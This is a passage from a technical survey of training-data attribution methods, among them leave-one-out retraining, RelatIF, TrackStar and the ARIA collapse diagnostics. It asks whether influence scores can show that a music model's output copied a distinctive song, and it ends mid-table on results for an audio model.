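*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) gives a small example in which a classifier trains on eight points in four clusters of three, two, two and one. The classifier labels new points near a cluster correctly as long as it trained on at least one member of that cluster. Removing any single point from the three larger clusters therefore changes nothing, so leave-one-out retraining gives all seven of those points a value of zero and only the isolated point a positive value. However, removing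 any whole cluster makes the classifier fail on new points near it.

Scores that average over many subsets soften this result but do not solve the problem. If a cluster of n interchangeable points is worth u in total, Data Shapley gives each member u/n. Data Banzhaf, which averages over random subsets that include each example with probability one half, gives each member u/2ⁿ⁻¹, or u/16 for a cluster of five, because a member adds value only when all the others are absent. Meeus and colleagues also trained on random halves, but their records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique records. The copies were probably not fully interchangeable, because a model learns more from several versions of an answer than from one.

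Like the influence function, none of these scores separates 1,000 copies of one lyric from a progression in 1,000 unrelated songs. To do that, one has to remove a work together with all its copies:

| What the corpus contains | Effect of removing one file | Effect of removing one work with all its copies |
|---|---|---|
| A melody in a single recording | Large | Large |
| A melody from one work, in 1,000 copies | Near zero | Large |
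| A chord progression in 1,000 independent works | Near zero | Near zero |

The table assumes that the model learned the material and could not easily have predicted it from general patterns. It also assumes that each cluster contains versions of a single work. Removing every file that contains the progression would probably also have a large effect, but this would show only that the model learned the progression from the corpus, not how many writers had used it. Somebody therefore has to decide which files are versions of the same work before retraining, because influence scores can't be used to determine this.

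### Removing the whole cluster

In the experiments closest to this test, the choice of what to remove greatly changed the result. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens. They then collected 50-token sequences from the training data that a model could complete exactly when given the first 25 tokens. The smallest model could do this for about 77,000 sequences and the largest for about 176,000. Liu and colleagues removed these sequences from the corpus and trained new models from scratch.

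When Liu and colleagues removed only exact copies, the new models still completed up to 40% of the sequences word for word. They searched the corpus for near-duplicates of a random sample of these sequences and found some for every one. When they then deleted every passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the new models completed only about 1%.

The type of text that survived also changed. Survivors of the weak filter included famous quotations, while survivors of the strict filter were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having seen the exact text, such as counting in Roman numerals. Models trained on different data could also complete a larger share of the strict filter's survivors than of the weak filter's. These results roughly match the prediction in the table that removing copies of a particular text also removes the material that depends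 on them, while general patterns remain.

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports a similar result for email addresses. Some models began to reproduce addresses from earlier training data only after training on further text. The data contained no exact duplicates of these addresses, but it contained overlapping text, such as the same names. Removing the overlapping text from the latest batch and repeating that stage of training left only 10 of the 177 addresses memorised.

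A larger training run confirms that exact removal is too weak. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated Liu and colleagues' test while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word without having seen them in that form. The corpus and sequences differed from Liu and colleagues', so the increase from 40% does not measure the effect of scale.

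#### How wide to draw the cluster

Versions of a sequence can contribute to a model's memory of it even when they differ quite a lot. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted artificial sequences of 100 tokens into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books. They used the model's loss to guess which sequences were in its training data, and scored the guesses on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten exact copies gave a score of 0.90, and a single copy gave 0.59. When nine of the ten copies had four tokens replaced, the score was still 0.87, and with 32 tokens replaced it was 0.68. In the Pile, a widely used text corpus, they found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences had at least one other version that differed by no more than four tokens.

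A cluster that leaves out such versions is too narrow, and removing it will make a distinctive passage look common. A cluster can also be too wide. Five tokens is about the length of a stock phrase, so Liu and colleagues' strict filter must also have deleted passages by writers who had never seen each other's work. Some of the fall from 40% to 1% may therefore come from removing common material. A cluster for the song in the opening case should include its remasters, live recordings and cover versions, which all carry the melody, but not ballads that merely use the same four chords.

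#### Estimating the effect without retraining

Retraining experiments can require thousands of training runs even for tiny corpora. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a test that removed 50 sequences one at a time from a corpus of only 1,024. The test took 2,550 training runs because everything was repeated 50 times to average out differences between runs. Removing a whole cluster at once takes fewer runs than removing each of its members separately, but still far too many for a large commercial model.

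Adding up individual scores takes little compute but is unreliable for a cluster of copies. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of examples in the group, which is positive when the two push the model in similar directions. On six combinations of data set and small model, the corrected estimates ranked groups much closer to the order found by actual retraining than the plain sums did. However, the correction covers only how the loss responds when the parameters change. The plain sum is still used to estimate how far they change, and in the one-weight example it was about 1,000 times too small for the full group. The corrected estimate could therefore still be far too low for a large cluster of copies.

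*GUDA* (2026) approximates the removal of a group of training images from an image generator by making the trained model "unlearn" that group, then measures how the model's behaviour changes. In its tests on CIFAR-10, TRAK and a TRAK variant, which both score individual images, identified the influential groups less well than plain image similarity did. A second test used art styles as the groups. These are much broader than the copies of one work, so it is still unclear how well unlearning would isolate a single song.

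### From small models to a particular product

Most of these results come from models with at most about three billion parameters, and the most detailed come from much smaller models or from a short period of extra training. Evidence from larger models suggests that memorisation increases with size. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) studied the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and found stronger and longer-lasting memorisation in the larger ones. The pattern of memorisation over the course of training in the 410-million-parameter model was a good predictor of the pattern in the largest model, which gives some reason to trust small experiments as a guide to larger models.

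The basic experiment can also be run with less computation. *TRAP* (2026) shows that two models, each trained on its own random half of the data, are enough to give an estimate of counterfactual memorisation that is correct on average. Any single estimate is noisy because it depends on how the data was split and on chance in the two training runs.

Lesci and colleagues raise a more basic objection to using such averages in a dispute. An average over hundreds of new models describes what models with a certain architecture and training procedure tend to memorise. A court or licensing body would usually want to know what one company's finished model memorised. That model may have trained on the song unusually late, when Lesci and colleagues found that memorisation is strongest. Their own method measures memorisation in a specific model by comparing checkpoints saved before and after it trained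 on a batch of examples, using examples it never trained on as a control. But the method gives an average for the whole batch, so it cannot provide a figure for one song.

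## Separating influence on one output from influence on every output

Training examples with global influence can rank near the top for almost any output, including the eight bars. Several corrections remove much of this influence from the scores. A high corrected score shows that an example matters more for one output than for others, but not that the output borrowed something distinctive.

### Why the same examples keep coming first

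An influence score is the dot product of the query's gradient and the parameter movement a training example causes. It therefore equals the gradient's length times the movement's length times the cosine of the angle between them. The query's gradient is the same for every training example, so the ranking depends only on how far each example moves the parameters and in which direction.

Suppose the song moves the parameters by 1 unit and has a cosine of 0.8 with the eight bars, while a damaged recording moves them by 10 units and has a cosine of only 0.1. If the query's gradient has length 1, the song scores 0.8 and the damaged recording scores 1.0. The damaged recording will also outscore well-matched songs on any other query with which it has a cosine of 0.1.

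Outliers cause large movements because the model predicts them badly, and a bad prediction produces a large gradient. When Barshan and colleagues listed the five most influential CIFAR-10 images for each query, the model assigned those images' recorded labels an average probability of only 0.51. In their simple two-class problem on a plane, a single outlier was the most influential example for every query in one large region, and one of five other badly predicted points was the most influential for each query elsewhere.

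This repetition also appears when influence is measured directly, so it is not just an error in the formula. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) makes such measurements by training a finished model further. On SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the same two of the tested training examples were the most influential in almost all cases. Someone looking for faults in the data would want to know about those two sentences, but they do little to explain why the model judged a particular review as it did.

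### Dividing out the size of the effect

RelatIF (relative influence) ranks training examples by how much they affect the model's output for the query, given a fixed amount of change to the whole model. Barshan and colleagues measure that change in two ways, each of which leads to a constrained optimization problem.

One version limits how far the parameters may move. Let I(q, z) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) be the influence function without the factor 1/n, and let ε be the change in the weight of example z. The problem is to find the z and ε that change the loss on q the most, subject to

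‖θ(ε) − θ(0)‖² ≤ δ²

where δ is a small allowance. Changing the weight by ε moves the parameters by −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z) and changes the loss on q by −ε I(q, z). The effect grows in proportion to ε, so the best choice is the largest ε within the limit, which is δ / ‖H⁻¹ ∇L(z)‖. Putting this back into the loss change and dropping δ, which is the same for every example, gives

θ-relative influence = I(q, z) / ‖H⁻¹ ∇L(z)‖

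The other version limits how much the model's predictions may change. It requires that

E[(L(z′, θ(ε)) − L(z′, θ(0)))²] ≤ δ²

where the average runs over examples z′ whose labels come from the model's own predictions. Barshan and colleagues replace H here with the Fisher matrix F, which averages products of gradients over the same model-generated labels and is close to H when the model fits the data well. The expected squared change is then ε² I(z, z), so the largest permitted ε is δ / √I(z, z), and the score becomes

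ℓ-relative influence = I(q, z) / √I(z, z)

The quantity I(z, z) is the influence function's estimate of self-influence. Retraining experiments found that self-influence is high for many rare examples and lower for those with near-duplicates. Dividing by the square root of I(z, z) therefore removes some of the evidence that an example is rare, along with the unwanted effect of outliers.

Both formulas rank examples by a cosine. The θ-relative version uses the ordinary cosine between the query's gradient and each example's parameter movement. The ℓ-relative version uses a cosine in which F⁻¹ gives more weight to directions of low curvature. Both formulas omit the division by the length of the query's gradient, which doesn't affect the ranking because that length is the same for every example. In the example above, the song now scores 0.8 and the damaged recording 0.1.

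On CIFAR-10, the RelatIF correction increased the number of different images in the top-five lists for 10,000 queries from 4,869 to an average of 26,430. The model gave the images in the RelatIF lists an average probability of about 0.93 for their recorded labels, so most were ordinary examples that it already classified well.

Barshan and colleagues then checked the correction on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, they removed the training image that each method ranked first and retrained the classifier with the same random seed.

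| Average effect of removing the top-ranked image | Influence function | θ-relative | ℓ-relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in loss on the test image | 0.0106 | 0.0084 | 0.0086 |
| Distance the parameters moved | 0.039 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Overall change in loss across the training images | 0.879 | 0.080 | 0.068 |

The training images RelatIF chose had about 80% as much effect on the test image as those the influence function chose, and about a tenth as much effect on everything else. That is a good tradeoff for explaining a prediction. But RelatIF is not a more accurate estimate of what removal would do, since the influence function's choices had the larger effect on the test image.

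### Discounting what the queries share

Dividing by size does not help if many queries have gradients that point in similar directions. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five language-model tests in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and structured data, and compared gradient directions between the resulting 35 data sets in eight models. Data sets with similar answer formats but different questions had a cosine near 0.4, after a correction for noise in individual gradients. The cosine was about zero when the questions were the same but the type of answer differed.

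The experiment covers only the gradients of answers to short questions, so the figure of 0.4 may not apply to music. But it shows that a high cosine can come from the form of a text. For a music model, the equivalent might be the way a recording starts or its overall sound quality.

TrackStar corrects for this problem. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed the method to trace facts in an 8-billion-parameter language model back to 365 million passages of web text. Their queries followed templates, as in "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". With a standard curvature correction, many of the top-ranked passages resembled the template but had nothing to do with the fact.

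For any text x, whether a query or a training passage, TrackStar computes

G(x) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(x) / √V)

The method first divides each entry of the gradient by √V, the typical size of that entry, which the training software had already recorded. The random matrix P then shortens the result to 65,536 numbers, and R^(−1/2) shrinks the directions in which gradients are usually large. The influence score is the cosine between G(z) and G(q), which is the same as ℓ-relative influence except that it also divides by the length of G(q).

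The new element is the matrix R, which takes the place of the curvature matrix:

R = λ R_eval + (1 − λ) R_train

R_train measures how large the training gradients are in each direction, and R_eval measures the same for a set of evaluation queries. Every query contains the template, so R_eval is large in the template's direction, and multiplying by R^(−1/2) shrinks both the query and training gradients along that direction.

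Suppose gradients have only two directions, one for the template and one for a particular fact. R_train is 1 in both, while R_eval is 100 for the template and almost 0 for the fact, because few queries concern that fact. The query's gradient is 10 along the template and 1 along the fact. With R_train alone, a passage that shares only the template has a cosine of 0.995 with the query, and one that shares only the fact has a cosine of 0.10. With λ = 0.9, the mixed matrix is 90.1 for the template and 0.1 for the fact. The template passage's cosine then falls to 0.32, and the fact passage's rises to 0.95.

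Chang and colleagues used a mixed matrix because R_eval alone would give far too much weight to directions that are rare among the queries, and with few queries it may not be invertible. They chose λ to reduce the weight of about 1,000 of the 65,536 components, which gave λ = 0.90 for a set of Wikipedia sentences and λ = 0.99 for the web passages. The normalisation and the mixed matrix each made TrackStar better at finding passages that state the queried fact.

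Chang and colleagues also call the choice of what to discount "somewhat subjective" and note that any set of examples could define it. An analyst who built R_eval from hundreds of pop ballads would discount the four chords in the opening case, while one who built it from techno tracks would not. For open-ended requests such as stories, Chang and colleagues used R_train alone. Music generation is closer to story writing than to filling in a template, so it may also lack an obvious set of queries for building R_eval.

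#### How far this resembles the weighting of rare words

Text search engines deal with a similar problem by giving common words little weight. A standard weight is log(N/d), where N is the number of documents and d is the number that contain the word. Among 365 million passages, a word that occurs in half gets a weight of 0.7, and a surname that occurs in 1,000 gets 12.8. TrackStar similarly gives little weight to directions that are large in many gradients, but a direction that keeps its weight is not necessarily rare.

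However, R adds up squared gradient sizes, while a search engine counts documents. One passage with a component of 1,000 in some direction adds as much to R as a million passages with a component of 1. A few outliers can therefore make a direction look common.

Common material can also look rare if the model has learned it well. In the one-weight model, the only example of a pattern has a squared gradient of 0.25. With 1,000 examples, the squared gradients add up to about 0.001, because the model predicts all of them almost perfectly. A matrix built from these gradients would discount the single source more than the shared pattern, which is the opposite of what a search engine does. The true curvature avoids this error, and so does TRAK's matrix, which uses gradients of the model's output before the loss. Real music is never this predictable, so the gradients of most common material shrink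 much less, but the error could still matter for passages that a model predicts with near certainty.

The comparison also fails because R_eval depends on the queries, not the corpus. Suppose a record label collects 200 outputs that it suspects of copying one song and uses them as the evaluation set. These outputs share the song's melody, so the correction would discount the melody the label wants to trace.

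Neither approach counts distinct works. A search engine would count 5,000 fan postings of the famous lyric as 5,000 documents, and TrackStar would add up 5,000 gradients.

### Splitting finished scores into three levels

Han and colleagues developed a correction for the finished scores of any attribution method. They generated 480 outputs from each of their four further-trained music models, using eight prompts for each of 12 genres and five random seeds per prompt. They scored all 30,000 training segments against every output, with six methods and three variants of TRAK.

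The scores for different outputs have different averages and spreads, so the first step is to standardise them. If τ(i, t) is the score of training segment i for output t, then

z(i, t) = (τ(i, t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

where μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores for output t. Each standardised score is then the sum of three parts:

z(i, t) = global(i) + group(i, c) + specific(i, t)

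global(i) is the average of z(i, t) over all 480 outputs. Once this average is subtracted, a clustering algorithm sorts the outputs into 12 groups with similar patterns of scores, and group(i, c) is the segment's average remaining score in group c, the group containing output t. The specific part is what remains of z(i, t) after subtracting both averages. If the song has a standardised score of 5 for the eight bars, an average of 1 over all outputs and an average of 3 over the outputs in the same group, its global part is 1, its group part is 2 and its specific part is 2.

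Han and colleagues calculate each level's share of the scores by summing its squared values and dividing by the sum of the squared standardised scores. The three shares always add up to 100%. The table gives the range across the four models, and its last row shows what chance would produce.

| Method | Global | Group | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 11–40% | 11–21% | 48–72% |
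| Cosine of the two gradients | 11–40% | 11–21% | 48–72% |
| TracIn | 14–65% | 13–24% | 18–65% |
| LoGra | 6–13% | 7–10% | 77–87% |
| TRAK | 2–4% | 3–5% | 92–95% |
| Random scores | 0.2% | 2% | 98% |

All the methods showed more global and group influence than chance would produce, and TracIn's scores for the larger InspireMusic model were mostly global. TRAK had the highest specific share, but random scores would have an even higher one, because they have almost nothing in common from one output to the next. Since a high specific share can come from either precise attribution or noise, the shares need to be tested against the behaviour of retrained models.

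#### Removing the top segments at each level

Han and colleagues ran such a test for the gradient dot product and TRAK. For each level, they removed the 3,000 highest-scoring segments, a tenth of the training set, and retrained the model. They compared it with a model trained without 3,000 random segments, measuring the average log-probability per token that each assigned to the original outputs.

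The measure of influence differs by level. At the global level, it is the average change over all outputs. At the group level, it is the change in one group's outputs minus the change in the other groups' outputs. At the specific level, it is the change in the five targeted outputs from one prompt minus the change in outputs from other prompts in the same group.

Every result was in the expected direction. In the smaller MusicGen model, removing the top specific segments by TRAK score lowered the log-probability of the targeted outputs by 0.0072 more than it lowered that of the comparison outputs. The global figure was 0.0034 and the group figure was 0.0031. Across all models and both methods, the specific effect ranged from 0.003 to 0.023, so a typical token became 0.3% to 2.3% less probable.

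TRAK's specific scores therefore contain some signal, but the effects are small given that a tenth of the data was removed. One likely reason is that Han and colleagues started with four models that had already trained on other music and could have learned much of the material there. The effects still add up over a piece. Ten seconds of audio takes 750 tokens in InspireMusic, and a drop of 0.023 on each would make that exact sequence about 30 million times less probable. The test shows little about single songs, though, because a set of 3,000 segments could contain one important source or thousands of minor ones.

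The groups are also hard to interpret. In the smaller MusicGen model, removing a group's top TRAK segments harmed that group more than any other group in all 12 cases. But the groups hardly matched musical categories. With the gradient dot product, two outputs in the same group shared a genre about 10% of the time, against 8% by chance. The best match across all methods and features was 28%, for a measure of timbre. So an analyst can't assume that the group level contains what ballads have in common, such as the four chords.

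#### Direction matters more than size

RelatIF is based on the idea that some examples dominate because their effect is so large. Han and colleagues found little sign of this in their music models. The rank correlation between a segment's global score and its gradient length was at most 0.18 in absolute value, except for TracIn, where it reached 0.32. For every method, global score correlated more strongly with how well the segment's gradient aligned with the direction shared by the outputs' gradients, with values between 0.29 and 1.00. For the dot product and the cosine, a value near 1 is almost guaranteed by definition, so the weak correlation with length is the more informative result.

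The common direction is the average of the 480 output gradients, each scaled to length 1. If the gradients were unrelated, this average would have a length of about 0.05. The measured lengths were between 0.19 and 0.29, so the outputs did share a direction.

This explains why the dot product and the cosine have the same global share in the table. Dividing by length removes global influence that comes from long gradients, as in Barshan and colleagues' image models, but not influence that comes from a shared direction. In the music models, LoGra and TRAK did better because both reduce the weight of directions that many training gradients share. It is not clear why gradient length mattered so little. Averaging the loss over hundreds of tokens may make the segments' gradients more similar in length than those of single images.

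#### The specific level depends on the grouping

Han and colleagues also grouped the outputs by genre and recalculated the specific scores. For each output, they compared the 50 segments with the highest specific scores under the two grouping rules. Between 49% and 57% of the 50 segments changed for the dot product, the cosine and TracIn, and between 20% and 36% changed for the other methods.

Whether an example counts as "specific" to an output can therefore change from one reasonable rule to another. It also depends on which outputs are included. If all 480 outputs were slow pop ballads, much of what now counts as group influence would become global. If they were all imitations of the song in the opening case, the melody would raise the song's global score, and subtracting that score would hide the source.

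### Specific to an output is not the same as distinctive

Output-specific influence depends on how an example's score for one output compares with its scores for others. Whether material is distinctive depends on how many independent works contain it. All four combinations are possible:

| | In very few independent works | In many independent works |
|---|---|---|
| **Affects almost every output** | A fault in one damaged recording | The steady four-beat bar of most pop songs |
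| **Affects mainly this output** | An unusual melody | The twelve-bar blues, if no other output is a blues |

Corrections for global influence mostly remove material from the top row. They leave common content in place because the examples with the most global influence are often outliers, while common content is spread over thousands of ordinary examples with low individual scores.

Barshan and colleagues give a useful example, although they use it to make a different point. They trained a model to guess the language of a surname and asked which training names led it to classify "Vasyukov" as Russian. The influence function returned Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Jugai". RelatIF returned "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and other names ending in "kov". These names are much better explanations and are specific to the query, but the ending they share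 is one of the most common features of Russian surnames.

Retraining shows the same thing on a larger scale. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how small language models learn 15 grammatical patterns from about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They scored every sentence with ℓ-relative influence, using an EK-FAC curvature matrix. They set aside sentences that their filters identified as direct examples of a pattern and took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained. Retraining without these 60,000 lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 percentage points, compared with a median of only 0.3 points on the other patterns.

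This is strong evidence of specific influence, but the influence came from 60,000 sentences and concerned grammar, which nobody owns. The queries were sets of several hundred sentence pairs, so the influence was specific to a pattern rather than to one output. A single output that uses an unusual chord sequence could also show specific influence if the other outputs in the comparison do not use that sequence.

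#### What normalisation removes

The raw size of an influence score contains some information about rarity. *Integrated Influence* (2025) criticises leave-one-out retraining for removing only what is unique to an example and leaving in what it shares with others, but this limitation is useful for finding distinctive material.

Full normalisation discards this information, which is why every contributing example in the one-weight model had a cosine of 1. The ℓ-relative score is 0.71 for the sole source and 0.03 for one of the 1,000, but only because it does not divide by the query's length. That length is the same for every example in a ranking, so it doesn't affect their order, and TrackStar divides by it, as cosine similarity does.

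There are still good reasons to normalise. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) deals with attackers who plant groups of related examples in the training data. The planted examples lower one another's loss until their gradients almost vanish, so ordinary influence scores can miss the whole group. Scaling every gradient to length 1 prevents small gradients from lowering the scores. The same step should help find the 5,000 fan postings of the famous lyric, which a raw score would rank low.

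#### Counting near-ties

After full normalisation, the only remaining sign of how common something is would be the number of examples with almost the same score. A sole source would have the highest score with no others close to it, while a chord progression found in 1,000 songs would give all 1,000 nearly the same score.

Copies also produce tied scores. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* notes that most gradient-based methods give identical training examples identical scores. A thousand nearly tied scores could therefore come from 1,000 different songs or from 1,000 uploads of one song.

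Counting also requires the method to find all the examples that share the material. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. When 50 differently worded documents stated the same fact, EK-FAC placed only about 45% of them in its top 50, and TRAK placed fewer than 10%. Most of the other gradient-based methods, including TrackStar, did poorly regardless of the number of documents. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the query reduced TRAK's figure to nearly zero.

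A short list of near-ties is therefore weak evidence that material is rare. If the song in the opening case scores 0.60 and the next recording scores 0.30, the song may be the only source, or the method may have missed hundreds of other songs with the same tune. A long list is more useful because someone can listen to the recordings and check what they share. If 2,000 recordings by different writers score between 0.58 and 0.60, and all contain the four chords but not the melody, the song probably ranks first because of the chords.

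## Checking that scores respond to the output

An attribution method can rank the training examples in almost the same order whatever the output. This failure, called score collapse, would make the song's top rank for the eight bars meaningless. *ARIA*, by Han and colleagues, proposes a check that needs only the scores and no retraining. It also measures which musical aspects the top-ranked tracks share.

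### Diagnosing a table of scores

The check starts from a matrix with one row per training segment and one column per output. Han and colleagues compute four numbers from it, all of which should be low.

The first is the average correlation between outputs:

κ = average of |C(j, k)| over all pairs of different outputs j and k

where C(j, k) is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between columns j and k. A κ near 1 means that the outputs all get much the same pattern of scores.

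Two more measures come from a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into a sum of components. Within a component, every output has the same list of segment scores, multiplied by a number specific to that output. A component's energy is the sum of its squared entries, and the energies of all the components add up to the total for the matrix. The ratio r₁ is the largest component's share of that total, and r₂:₅ is the combined share of the next four.

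The last is the share of the energy that comes from column means:

p = average over outputs of M μ² / (sum of the output's squared scores)

where M is the number of segments and μ is their mean score for that output. If p is near 1, all segments get nearly the same score.

Here are two small matrices, one healthy and one collapsed, for three outputs: the eight bars of ballad, a techno track and a blues.

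| Training recording | Healthy: ballad | techno | blues | Collapsed: ballad | techno | blues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The song | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| A techno recording | −1 | 3 | −1 | −4 | −1 | −4 |
| A blues recording | −1 | −1 | 3 | −4 | −4 | −1 |
| A damaged recording | −1 | −1 | −1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Every column has a mean of zero, so the correlation between two columns is their dot product divided by the sum of squares of either column. In the healthy matrix the correlation is −4/12, which gives κ = 0.33. In the collapsed matrix it is 105/114, which gives κ = 0.92. The healthy value is this high only because there are four recordings. With the same pattern and 5,000 recordings, it would be 0.0002.

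The healthy matrix has a total energy of 36, split into components of 16, 16 and 4, so r₁ is 16/36, or 0.44. With three outputs, r₁ cannot go below 0.33. The leading component of the collapsed matrix is the list (−3, −3, −3, 9), repeated for every output. It accounts for 324 of the total energy of 342, so r₁ is 0.95. Subtracting it leaves (2, −1, −1, 0) for the ballad, which ranks the song first. So a collapsed matrix can still contain some information about individual outputs.

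p is zero in both matrices, so it doesn't detect this collapse. It can also indicate a collapse when there is none. Adding 10 to every score in the healthy matrix changes no ranking and leaves κ at 0.33, but raises p from 0 to 0.97 and r₁ from 0.44 to 0.97. Since attribution depends on the ranking, κ is the most reliable of the four.

κ ignores the sign of the correlation, so it counts two exactly opposite rankings as a perfect match. It will also rightly be high if all the outputs imitate one song, so the outputs have to be varied. Because κ is an average, it can be low even when there is a problem with one column. In the opening case, an analyst should also correlate the scores for the eight bars with those for unrelated music.

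A high κ does not prove that the scores are wrong, either. In retraining tests of the three-level decomposition, Han and colleagues found that influence shared by all outputs is real. But this shared influence cannot explain why one output differs from another.

### Comparing the diagnostics with retraining

Han and colleagues tested whether the diagnostics track accuracy by comparing them with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a standard test based on retraining. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed the LDS in *TRAK* because inspecting top-ranked examples by eye is subjective and measuring the true influence of each example takes too much computation.

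The LDS tests whether attribution scores predict what happens when a model trains on only part of its data. For a query q, one draws random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training set, all of the same size. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the attribution scores τ of its members:

g(S) = sum of τ(q, z) over the examples z in S

One then trains a model on each subset and measures its output f(S) on the query, such as the log-probability it gives the eight bars. The LDS is the rank correlation between g and f across the subsets, averaged over queries. If the predictions for four subsets are 5, 4, 2 and 1 and the measured outputs are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3, the two rankings differ only in the order of the middle two subsets, so the correlation is 0.8.

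*dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already published the retrained models needed for a small music generator. The generator has 13 million parameters and was trained on 5,000 segments of the piano collection MAESTRO, represented as notes rather than audio. The benchmark includes 178 generated outputs and calculates the LDS with 50 models, each trained on a random half of the data.

| Method | LDS | κ | r₁ | r₂:₅ | p |
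|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, averaged over 10 models | 0.318 | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.067 | 0.0002 |
| TracIn | 0.149 | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.229 | 0.037 |
| Cosine of the two gradients | 0.112 | 0.123 | 0.137 | 0.241 | 0.038 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.089 | 0.129 | 0.147 | 0.238 | 0.035 |

In Han and colleagues' figures, shown here, only κ and r₁ rank the methods in the same order as the LDS, although they write that all four diagnostics do. r₂:₅ swaps the last two methods, and p ranks the gradient dot product second instead of last.

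Two matching orders out of four is weak support, especially since κ and r₁ measure closely related things. The three lower-ranked methods are also variations on one calculation, and each LDS comes from only 50 retrained models, so the order of those three may not be reliable. The comparison does show that TRAK is clearly ahead of the others on the LDS and all four diagnostics.

Low diagnostic values don't mean that the scores are accurate. Random numbers in a matrix of this size would give a κ of about 0.011, an r₁ of about 0.008, an r₂:₅ of about 0.03 and a p of 0.0002. These values would be lower than TRAK's on three diagnostics and equal on the fourth, even though the random scores would have an LDS of about zero. The check can therefore rule out a score matrix, but a matrix that passes may still fail to identify any sources.

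#### How much the LDS itself can establish

Even a perfect method would not reach an LDS of 1, because training twice on the same subset gives slightly different models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that this noise divides the (Pearson) correlation by √(1 + λ/R), where R is the number of training runs per subset and λ is the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. With one run per subset, a perfect method would reach only about 0.48 for an image classifier, where the median λ was 3.43, and about 0.85 for a small language model, where λ was 0.39. Nobody seems to have measured λ for the piano model, so it is hard to judge TRAK's score of 0.318.

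The LDS also tests only sums of scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two different accounts of how examples combine can produce the same individual scores, and the LDS cannot distinguish them. This matters for common material, such as a chord progression that many songs share. As in the one-weight model, removing half of those songs changes little, and the LDS never tests removing all of them. It also doesn't test the top-ranked song separately, since that song's score is one of thousands in each sum.

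### Which musical aspects the top-ranked tracks share

The second part of ARIA takes the 300 training tracks (or segments, for the piano model) that a method ranks highest for an output and measures how alike they are in each of several musical aspects. Han and colleagues chose these aspects because courts and musicologists also compare melody, harmony and rhythm separately. For the piano model, the aspects are melody, harmony, rhythm, dynamics and texture.

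The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute features for every track, such as a count of how often each pitch occurs.
2. For each feature, average the similarity over all pairs of tracks in the group of 300.
3. Do the same for 200 random groups of 300 training tracks.
4. Subtract the random groups' mean from the group's figure and divide by their standard deviation.

Averaging the results for an aspect's features and standardising again gives a z-score for that aspect. A z-score of 0 means that the tracks are about as alike as a random group, and about 2.5% of random groups would score above 1.96. A large z-score need not mean a strong resemblance, because averages over so many pairs vary little between random groups. If random groups had an average similarity of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a group averaging 0.43 would have a z-score of 3.

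In the piano model, TracIn's top segments had a z-score of 2.27 for harmony, compared with 0.38 for TRAK's. Han and colleagues attribute this to collapse. That is doubtful, because TracIn's κ of 0.106 means the scores for one output typically explain only about 1% of the variation in the scores for another. Removing the leading component also left the z-scores for all four methods almost unchanged. TracIn may instead give higher scores to groups of segments with similar harmony.

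These z-scores compare the retrieved tracks with one another, not with the output. A single source also has little effect on them. A group of 300 tracks has 44,850 pairs, and any one song is in only 299 of them, or 0.7%. Even if the song in the opening case were the only source of the melody, adding it to the group would barely change the melody score. The melody feature also could not identify the tune, because it counts how often each interval occurs and ignores the order.

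Very common material can go undetected too. If nearly every track in the corpus used the same four chords, the random groups would share them, and the z-score for harmony would stay near zero. A high z-score indicates that the retrieved tracks have more in common than random groups from the corpus do, but it does not show how rare the shared material is in the wider repertoire.

### Results for a model that generates audio

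Han and colleagues then applied the check to a larger model that generates sound in three stages. The semantic stage plans the broad content, the coarse stage produces rough audio codes, and the fine stage adds detail. The model was trained on 67,219 tracks from the Free Music Archive, and each stage had 7,148 outputs to attribute. Calculating the LDS would have taken far too much retraining.

The tests covered four attribution methods at each stage, including FactGraSS, which is similar to LoGra but compresses gradients differently. The audio version of ARIA covers rhythm, harmony and timbre. It leaves out melody, the aspect that matters most for the eight bars, because software cannot yet extract it reliably from a full mix.

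| Method and stage | κ | r₁ | p | Timbre z-score | After removing the leading component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine, coarse | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | +29.56 | −7.57 |
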